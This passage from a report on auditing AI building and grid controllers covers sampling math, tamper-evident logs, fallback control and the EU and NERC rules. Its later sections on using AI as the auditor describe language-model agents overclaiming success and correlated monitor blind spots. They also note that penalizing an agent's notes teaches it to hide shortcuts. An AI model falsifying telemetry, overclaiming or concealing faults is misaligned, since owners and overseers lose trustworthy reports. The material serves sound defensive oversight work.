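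The experiment had used back-checks to measure auditors' accuracy, so without them it is hard to know whether auditors stayed honest. The closest thing to a later test is *Other important issues*, a chapter of a review that India's Comptroller and Auditor General published in 2022. It examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated the plant's total air pollution emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some of the auditors' chimney readings also disagreed with the board's inspections and with continuous monitors.

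A mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor invented anything, since emissions vary from day to day. The 26 reports also included power plants and refineries, which differ from the small and medium-sized plants in the experiment. Still, the review suggests that no one was checking the system closely. The state government had cut the board's approved posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, while the number of plants the board oversaw kept growing.

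Members of the same team later ran a trial in Surat, but it tested emissions trading and relied on continuous monitors, so it didn't replicate the audit reform. A national version of the reform is only beginning. India issued its Environment Audit Rules in August 2025, and TaxTMI, a legal information site, reports that they assign registered auditors at random. A new agency is supposed to certify the auditors and monitor their performance, but the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting that agency on December 30, 2025, according to a ministry notice. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

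A company with 40 buildings could copy all the Gujarat reforms. It could keep a list of four qualified firms, draw one by lot for each building, pay a fixed fee high enough to cover real measurements, and have a second firm repeat one visit in five. The owner of a single building can at least choose and pay the auditor instead of leaving that to the vendor. If the owner also benefits from a favorable figure, for example in an emissions report to the city, the city should assign the auditor.

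### How many reports to check

An auditor rarely has time to check every report. As with randomly timed inspections, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one false report is $1 - (1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the share of reports that are false. To reach a chance $C$, the auditor therefore needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

checks, rounded up. With 5% of reports false and a target of 95%, that is 59.

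| Share of reports that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 59 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 2% | 149 | 70% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |

The formula assumes a large pool of reports. If there are only 200 and 10 are false, 51 checks are enough.

If 1% of reports were false, an auditor who checked 59 of them would find no false ones more than half the time, so a clean result doesn't show that every report is true. Finding some false reports gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If 3 of the 59 were false, the estimate would be about 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

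Each check also has to be accurate. If a check recognizes a false report only 70% of the time, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 88%, and the auditor needs 85 checks to get back to 95%. If a check also wrongly flags 2% of honest reports, an auditor who makes 59 checks should expect about one false accusation, so a flagged report should be checked again before anyone acts on it.

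Even a modest rate of checking can deter someone who cheats repeatedly. If each reading has a 20% chance of being back-checked, as in Gujarat, an auditor who invents one reading probably won't be caught, but for an auditor who invents ten, the chance that none of them is back-checked is only 11%.

### If the audited party can predict the sample

As with scheduled inspections, checks that the vendor can predict catch nothing. Suppose the auditor always includes the two largest chillers on the first Monday of the month, and these account for 40 of the 59 checks. The vendor can make sure those 40 reports are true. Only the other 19 can catch anything, and the chance of finding a false report falls to

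$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

The safest method is to draw the sample after the vendor has submitted the reports and can no longer change them. This requires an independent record, because nobody can measure last Tuesday's room temperature today. If a separate logger has been running all year, the auditor can pick any hour from that year to check. Without one, the auditor has to take new measurements at times the vendor doesn't know in advance.

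The owner or the auditor should draw the sample from a list of every report that was due. If the list includes only the reports that arrived, a controller can avoid a check by failing to report, as the plants in Gujarat could. If a sampled report never arrived, the auditor should record it as missing and find out why, rather than replace it with the next one on the list.

Reports from controllers with the same software aren't independent. One bad update can make every report from 150 buildings false in the same way, and a single careful check may expose the error. The auditor learns more by checking some buildings on each software version than by checking dozens on the most common one.

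### What to inspect besides the readings

An accurate reading from March shows little about a controller the vendor updated in April. Auditors of an AI controller therefore have to establish what software it is running, what its objective is and what it can change.

| What to inspect | How to check it | A problem this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Compare hashes of the program, model and settings with those from the last audit | The vendor replaced the model after the acceptance test |
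| Training objective | Read the formula for the score and list every reading that feeds into it | The score includes audit results or demand-response payments |
| Write permissions | Use the controller's own account to try to change a harmless test record | The controller can edit the energy database |
| Changes since the last audit | Compare the logs of updates, settings and remote sessions with the maintenance records | Someone changed a calibration offset just before the savings improved |

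Testing the permissions is better than reading about them, because a system diagram may still show a one-way connection to the data store after an engineer has made it two-way during a repair.

A controller that keeps learning has a new version every time it adjusts its parameters. The vendor should save a copy at regular intervals so the auditor can run each copy on the same recorded data and compare the commands. For a language-model agent, the version includes the underlying model, the written instructions, the tools it can call and any memory it keeps. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, its behavior can change even when the software in the building stays the same. The contract should require notice of such changes, and the owner can rerun a fixed set of test cases after each one.

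The EU's AI Act of 2024 already covers parts of this list. It requires developers of high-risk systems to document, among other things, software versions, what the system is designed to optimize for, and changes over its lifetime. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so a program that only reduces an office's cooling bill will usually fall outside the category. The Act lets developers of the utility systems assess their own compliance without an outside auditor, which brings back the conflict of interest.

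In North America, version 4 of NERC's reliability standard CIP-010 requires operators of important grid computers to keep a record of the installed software and authorize changes to it. At the most critical sites, they must look for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days. The standard is a good model for the version and change checks, but it concerns cybersecurity and doesn't cover training objectives.

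Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs will miss too much. They want auditors to have access to the system's internal workings, code and training data, and to the developer's own test results. Auditors can often meet vendors' objections about exposing trade secrets by inspecting this material on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

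### The Los Angeles settlement

An independent auditor still depends on the audited party for much of the evidence. In 2020, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which monitors compliance with grid reliability standards in the western United States, audited the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, a city-owned utility. The utility's staff decided which documents to give WECC, even though the utility hadn't chosen WECC as its auditor.

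According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the utility left relevant material out of its answers to WECC's data requests, which made those answers false. The staff responsible, including some high-level personnel, knew about the material but said they couldn't find it. An outside consultant helping with the audit warned that leaving it out could look like hiding information, but the consultant and the utility then finalized the answers without it.

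The utility reported its own conduct to WECC in June 2023, about three years after the audit. FERC approved a settlement on October 2, 2025. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* lists a penalty of $350,000 and at least two years of compliance reports. The utility accepted the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied the alleged violations, which included intentionally submitting false, inaccurate or misleading information.

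Penalties for this kind of conduct are rare, according to the summary on Mondaq, so the case doesn't show how often it happens. The case involved documents rather than telemetry, and no AI system, but a vendor could just as easily tell an auditor that last year's update log is missing. Auditors can reduce this risk by copying logs from the equipment through a read-only account, and by getting the same fact from two sources, such as the vendor's update log and the building's network records. The contract can also treat a missing log as a failed check, so that the vendor doesn't benefit from losing it.

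The consultant's role also matters to building owners. When a vendor hires a consultant to prepare for an audit, the consultant may give good advice, but the vendor can ignore it and the auditor may never hear about it.

### Using AI as the auditor

An AI system could do much of this work cheaply. It can read a year's entire update log and compare thousands of settings with the previous version, whereas a person would have to sample. It could also make sampling more effective by picking out suspicious reports for closer inspection, as long as the auditor still draws some at random in case the system has missed a whole class of problems.

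Advani tested language models as checkers and found that they were poor at recognizing false claims of success. Smyth and colleagues found overclaiming on tasks that included a security audit and a configuration review, so an AI auditor may overclaim about its own audit. Fixed software should record which files the auditor opens, and a person should repeat some of the auditor's checks.

An AI auditor also needs access to independent meters, because a controller's logs can be consistent but false. The agents in Xia's simulated solar grid had this access.

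Another way to test any auditor, human or AI, is to plant errors and see whether the auditor reports them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something at random. They used back-checks instead because pollution already varied at random. A building's owner could alter a few entries in a copy of the logs before giving it to the auditor. An auditor that misses half of the planted errors is probably missing many real ones too.

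The risk is greatest when the auditor and the controller run on the same model. If a language-model agent misreads a maintenance record, another copy of the model may well misread it the same way. For example, if 5% of the agent's reports are false, an auditor built on a different model might recognize 80% of the false reports it checks, while one built on the same model might recognize 20%. After 59 random checks, the auditor on a different model has a 91% chance of having caught at least one false report, compared with 45% for the auditor on the same model. These recognition rates are invented, but an owner can estimate them by planting errors and counting how many each auditor catches.

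Buying the auditor from another company may not solve the problem, because two competing products can run on the same underlying model. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one public benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

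A shared vendor is a problem even if the two products run on different models. A company that sells both the controller and the software that audits it loses money when the audit finds a fault, like the auditors in Gujarat who depended on the plants for their fees. It may also be able to update both products at once. The owner should ask each supplier which model its product runs on and who can change it, and should have a person make some of the checks with a portable meter.

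## Keeping records and acting on a discrepancy

A technician with a portable meter can check what a chiller is using today, but an auditor who wants to know what it used last July needs records kept at the time. *The Smart Building's Evidence Problem* gives an invented but familiar example of how such records fall short. A parent asks a school for one week of air readings from a classroom. The system has averaged the carbon dioxide values, two days are missing, someone recalibrated a sensor midweek, and nobody recorded outdoor conditions.

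### What to record

| Record | Detail to keep | A later question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | Each value before averaging or correction, with the sensor's own timestamp | Did the room overheat for five minutes? |
| Commands | What the controller ordered, when, and under which account | Did the controller or a technician open the valve? |
| Software version | A hash of the program, model and settings | Did the savings improve the day after an update? |
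| Calibration | Date, reference instrument, and offset before and after | Did the room really warm by half a degree on Wednesday? |
| Gaps | Start, end and cause, with the raw record left empty | Do the missing hours fall on hot afternoons? |
| Outdoor conditions | Weather data from a source the vendor doesn't run | Was the equipment struggling, or was the day extreme? |

Storing every reading costs too little to justify keeping only averages. Twenty sensors that each report once a minute produce about 10.5 million readings a year, which take up roughly half a gigabyte.

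Records for a language-model agent should also include the instructions it received, each tool it called and what each tool returned. Fixed software around the agent should write these entries, because a summary by the agent is another self-report.

### Making later changes visible

An append-only store allows new entries but not edits or deletions. If a technician finds that a sensor read half a degree high, they add the correction as a new entry and the original stays. However, an administrator with full rights can often switch this protection off.

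Hashes can expose such a change. The log's software combines each new record $r_i$ with the previous hash $h_{i-1}$ and calculates a new one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces of data. If someone alters Tuesday's 3 pm reading, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

Someone who controls the whole log could still change the reading and recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, the owner sends the latest hash to an outsider once a day, for example by emailing it to the auditor. The hash is short, commonly 64 characters, and commits the vendor to everything recorded before it was sent. Readings recorded since the last email can still be changed, so a site with more at stake should send the hash every hour.

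A one-way data link, or data diode, is hardware that can carry signals in only one direction. If the controller sends its readings to the log through one, the controller can add entries but can't log in to the log's database, because logging in requires a reply. The controller also never learns whether a reading arrived, so the software numbers each entry to reveal losses and often sends everything twice.

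A hashed, append-only log can still contain false readings. At Buncefield, it would have preserved the stuck fuel gauge's constant level for the last three hours or so before the explosion, with proof that nobody had altered it. The log also protects data only from the first hash onward, so if the vendor's gateway rescales the readings before hashing them, the log protects the rescaled values. Readings should therefore be hashed as close to the sensor as possible, in a device the vendor can't configure.

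### What to do when two figures disagree

Suppose the vendor's software calculates that the office chiller used 838 kWh yesterday, and the owner's new meter shows 931 kWh. The gap is 11% of the reported figure, well above the 4% that random error could plausibly explain.

The owner should have someone copy the raw log, the settings and the software version before anyone restarts, recalibrates or updates anything, because a restart can wipe the memory that would reveal the cause. If the fault could hurt someone, the operators should switch to a safe fallback immediately and copy what they can afterwards.

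Timing and unit errors are worth ruling out next because the check takes minutes and they leave recognizable patterns:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The hourly curves match once one of them shifts by an hour | One clock ignores daylight saving time |
| One cooling figure is 3.5 times the other | Kilowatts against tons of refrigeration |
| One energy figure is 3.6 times the other | Megajoules against kilowatt-hours |
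| One figure is exactly 10 or 1,000 times the other | A misplaced decimal point or a wrong prefix |
| The meter shows a third of the expected power | One of three current sensors is on backwards |

In this example the meter reads 11% higher in every hour of the chiller's run, which fits none of these patterns.

The owner then needs a third source that depends on neither of the first two. A technician clamps a portable meter around the chiller's cables for a day. Its reading is within 1% of the permanent meter's, so the vendor's figure is probably the wrong one. Tracing that figure back to its sensors shows that the error is in the assumed coefficient of performance of 5. The chiller is dirty and its real coefficient is 4.5, which accounts for the whole gap without any cheating.

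Next, the owner takes the suspect figure out of every decision that uses it. If the technician can't come for a month, the owner should do this before the third measurement. The vendor's fee is half the claimed saving, so at 15 cents per kWh it has been earning $6.90 a day for a daily saving of 92 kWh that didn't exist. The owner can withhold that fee from the last date the two figures agreed. If the controller learns from the electricity figure, the vendor also has to stop training it on that figure. The old entries stay in the log, and a new entry marks them as disputed.

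The last step, falling back to simpler control, isn't always necessary. The false figure here affects only the fee, so the owner can have the chiller cleaned and leave the controller on. If the suspect reading were a water temperature that the controller acts on, the building should go back to its old fixed rules. If those rules used the same sensor, someone would have to set the chiller by hand, using a separate thermometer.

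Falling back to rule-based control is usually cheap for one building. A week under the old rules would cost this chiller's owner about $100 in extra electricity, based on the 9% and 13% savings in the trials that switched between AI and rule-based control. Grid operators should switch home batteries over in groups, because a thousand batteries leaving automatic control at the same moment can disturb the grid.

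The old controls also have to work when someone needs them. Running them for a few days each season tests them, keeps the staff in practice and provides fresh data for the baseline. The owner should decide in advance who can end a fallback and what evidence they need, such as two weeks of agreement with the independent meter.

### Setting the alarm threshold

How large a gap should trigger this procedure depends on what a false alarm costs. Let $\sigma$ be the uncertainty of the gap in a weekly comparison, $\delta$ the average gap that a real fault would cause, and $p$ the chance that a fault is present in a given week. A false alarm costs $C_F$ and a missed fault costs $C_M$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

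$$t = \frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{(1-p)\,C_F}{p\,C_M}$$

With invented but plausible values of 2% for $\sigma$, 6% for $\delta$, 2% for $p$ and $600 for a missed fault, the results are:

| Response to an alarm | Cost if false | Threshold | False alarms | Chance of catching a fault in one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the meter's display | $15 | 3.1% | 3 a year | 92% |
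| A technician visits | $150 | 4.7% | 1 every 2 years | 75% |
| The site shuts down for half a day | $3,000 | 6.7% | 1 every 45 years | 37% |

A site that shuts down at every alarm has to set its alarm threshold so high that it misses most faults in any given week. A two-stage response works better. Someone reads the display when there is a small discrepancy, and the site shuts down only if they confirm it.

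Requiring two weeks in a row above 4% also works well. It catches 71% of these faults within two weeks and raises a false alarm in about one pair of weeks in 2,000. Both figures assume that the errors in the two weeks are unrelated, which may not be true during a long heatwave.

The formula treats each week separately, so it overstates the loss from missing a persistent fault that the owner could catch the following week. At first, $p$ is a guess, but an owner who records how each alarm turned out can replace it after a year or two with a figure based on those records.

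### Guidance from nine security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint advice from nine government agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart led its publication in December 2025. The advice is for operators of critical infrastructure, but its definition of operational technology (systems that monitor and control physical equipment) includes building management systems.

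Several of its recommendations bear directly on false telemetry:

- Train staff to check the AI's output against alternative sensors. The examples include vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the human senses.
- Push data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection back in. Where data go on to business networks, the agencies prefer one-way transfer.
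- Make sure every process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and set the performance and safety thresholds at which it does.
- Limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine.

Pushing data out of the network works for an AI that only gives advice, but a controller that adjusts valves also needs a path back in. For such controllers, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points at which a person has to intervene.

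The agencies also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. A plant may have a manual mode that nobody on the night shift has ever used, which makes it a less reliable fallback.

The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They warn that such models can invent plausible but false data, which could lead operators into unsafe conditions. They cite no failure rates, and models have improved in the year since. The newer agents in Xia's simulated solar grid coped with false sensor data, but not always with a misleading note. A fixed limit switch isn't vulnerable to misleading notes, so the advice still seems right for safety functions. Whether it should extend to comfort settings or maintenance schedules is less clear, and the agencies don't say that it should.

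The guidance is voluntary. Companies that sell security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it, though most of the measures above don't require buying anything from them. The agencies leave open whether current tools for explaining an AI's decisions are good enough for industrial control. Until that question is settled, an independent measurement is a better check on a figure than the AI's explanation of it.

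### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for energy systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for high-risk AI will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

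The 2026 regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or convenience, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, gives examples for the grid. A system that watches grid data for anomalies to monitor stability or shutdown procedures would be high-risk, but one that forecasts demand while separate systems handle safety would not. The draft also limits the category to operators that a government has formally designated as critical, so the same software could be high-risk at one utility and unregulated at a smaller one.

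For systems that do qualify, the Act has three main requirements that help with false telemetry.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, but the article doesn't require raw sensor readings or protection against later edits. *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to keep the logs for at least six months, a minimum too short to compare one summer with the next.

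The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must be designed to let them override its output or stop it.

**Incident reports.** The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider, usually the vendor, to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The provider also may not change the AI system in a way that could affect the investigation without first telling the authorities, which makes preserving the evidence a legal duty.

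The deployer has to tell the provider about a serious incident "immediately". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that under draft guidance this means within 24 hours.

The incident rules have large gaps. The definition that the European Commission (2025) quotes in that draft covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A false reading that somebody catches before it causes such harm falls outside this definition, even if other users of the same software could learn from it. Under the AI Act, providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft says that other incidents involving critical infrastructure covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law,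 should be reported under that law instead.

The postponement doesn't mention the chapter that contains the incident rules, and that chapter has applied since August 2, 2026. But the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is probably little to report before then.

Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years without meeting the new requirements. The 2026 regulation doesn't specify when continued learning counts as a change to a controller's design, so buyers should settle this in the contract.

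### The position in North America

North American reliability bodies have published much less about AI as a controller. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the US Department of Energy after a 2023 executive order on AI, focuses on the potential benefits for grid reliability. A Level 3 alert, NERC's most serious kind, concerns AI mainly as a source of electricity demand. According to the plan that NERC (2026) circulated in April for publication on May 4, the alert covers large new loads such as data centers. Grid companies answer 29 multiple-choice questions and one open question about their precautions, which is quick because they don't have to submit supporting data, but also means that NERC is again relying on self-reports.

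HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a vendor's blog post, points out that NERC's security standards weren't written for AI that learns or updates frequently. Utilities that let AI operate equipment therefore have to apply general rules to it. CIP-010, the standard on software changes, works well for a program that somebody updates four times a year, but a model that retrains every night would need a new authorization each time. Freezing the model between approved updates would solve this, but the model would learn more slowly.

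Another standard, CIP-004, requires background checks and training for people with access to important grid computers. Some people in the industry have suggested a way to give AI agents similar access. A writer on Energy Central objects that nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure a problem in it has been fixed, and concludes that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the main grid. That argument would also rule out human operators, since nobody can definitively audit them either. A narrower version of the objection is sound, because a background check reveals a person's record and an AI agent has no equivalent record that would justify the same access. The writer's objection would still allow the advisory tools that grid operators mostly use now.

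### Contracts that discourage disclosure

Rules on logs and incidents work better when the vendor has a reason to report its own faults, but many contracts discourage this. Suppose a vendor discovers that the chiller figure has been wrong for 60 days. It owes the owner a $414 refund, and the contract adds a $500 penalty for any misreport, even one the vendor discloses itself. Reporting the fault would cost the vendor $914, while staying silent would cost it about $183 on average if the owner has only a 20% chance of finding the fault.

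A better contract drops the penalty for a fault that the vendor reports promptly. If $R$ is the refund, $P$ the penalty for a hidden fault and $q$ the chance of discovery, disclosure is then cheaper for the vendor when

$$P > R\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The penalty must exceed $1,656 if the chance of discovery is 20%, but only $46 if an independent meter raises that chance to 90%. Better measurement therefore lets the owner set a lower penalty, which a vendor is more likely to accept.

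One penalty for missing data is to fill the gap with the highest recent reading. This encourages the vendor to keep its sensors working, but it also makes inventing a reading more tempting than reporting the gap. The penalty for inventing data therefore has to be clearly larger than the penalty for a gap.

US regulators have used both parts of this remedy. The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy lets a company avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds the violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and meets other conditions. The agency can still recover what the company gained by breaking the rule. The policy doesn't cover violations that a legally required monitor detects, since the company has to report those anyway. In aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, and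 NASA removes the names before it shares the report.

Schemes that offer leniency for self-reported faults can attract companies that confess only when they expect to be caught. An owner can guard against this by offering the lenient terms only for faults that the vendor reports before an audit begins.

CISA and its partner agencies recommend that AI vendors tell customers about any sign that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, but they don't address why a vendor would volunteer this. The EU's 2026 regulation provides for fines when a company gives the EU's AI Office misleading information in reply to a request. This deters false answers but gives companies no reason to report a problem before they are asked. A contract can give vendors a reason by letting them keep lenient terms at all other customers' sites only if they report a fault at one.

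The terms should also protect people who work for the owner. If a technician's bonus depends on few open faults, the technician has a reason to leave a doubtful sensor out of the log. Similarly, penalizing an AI agent for what it writes about its shortcuts can teach it to stop mentioning them. An agent's fault reports should go to the people who repair the equipment, and the vendor should not use them to lower the agent's score.
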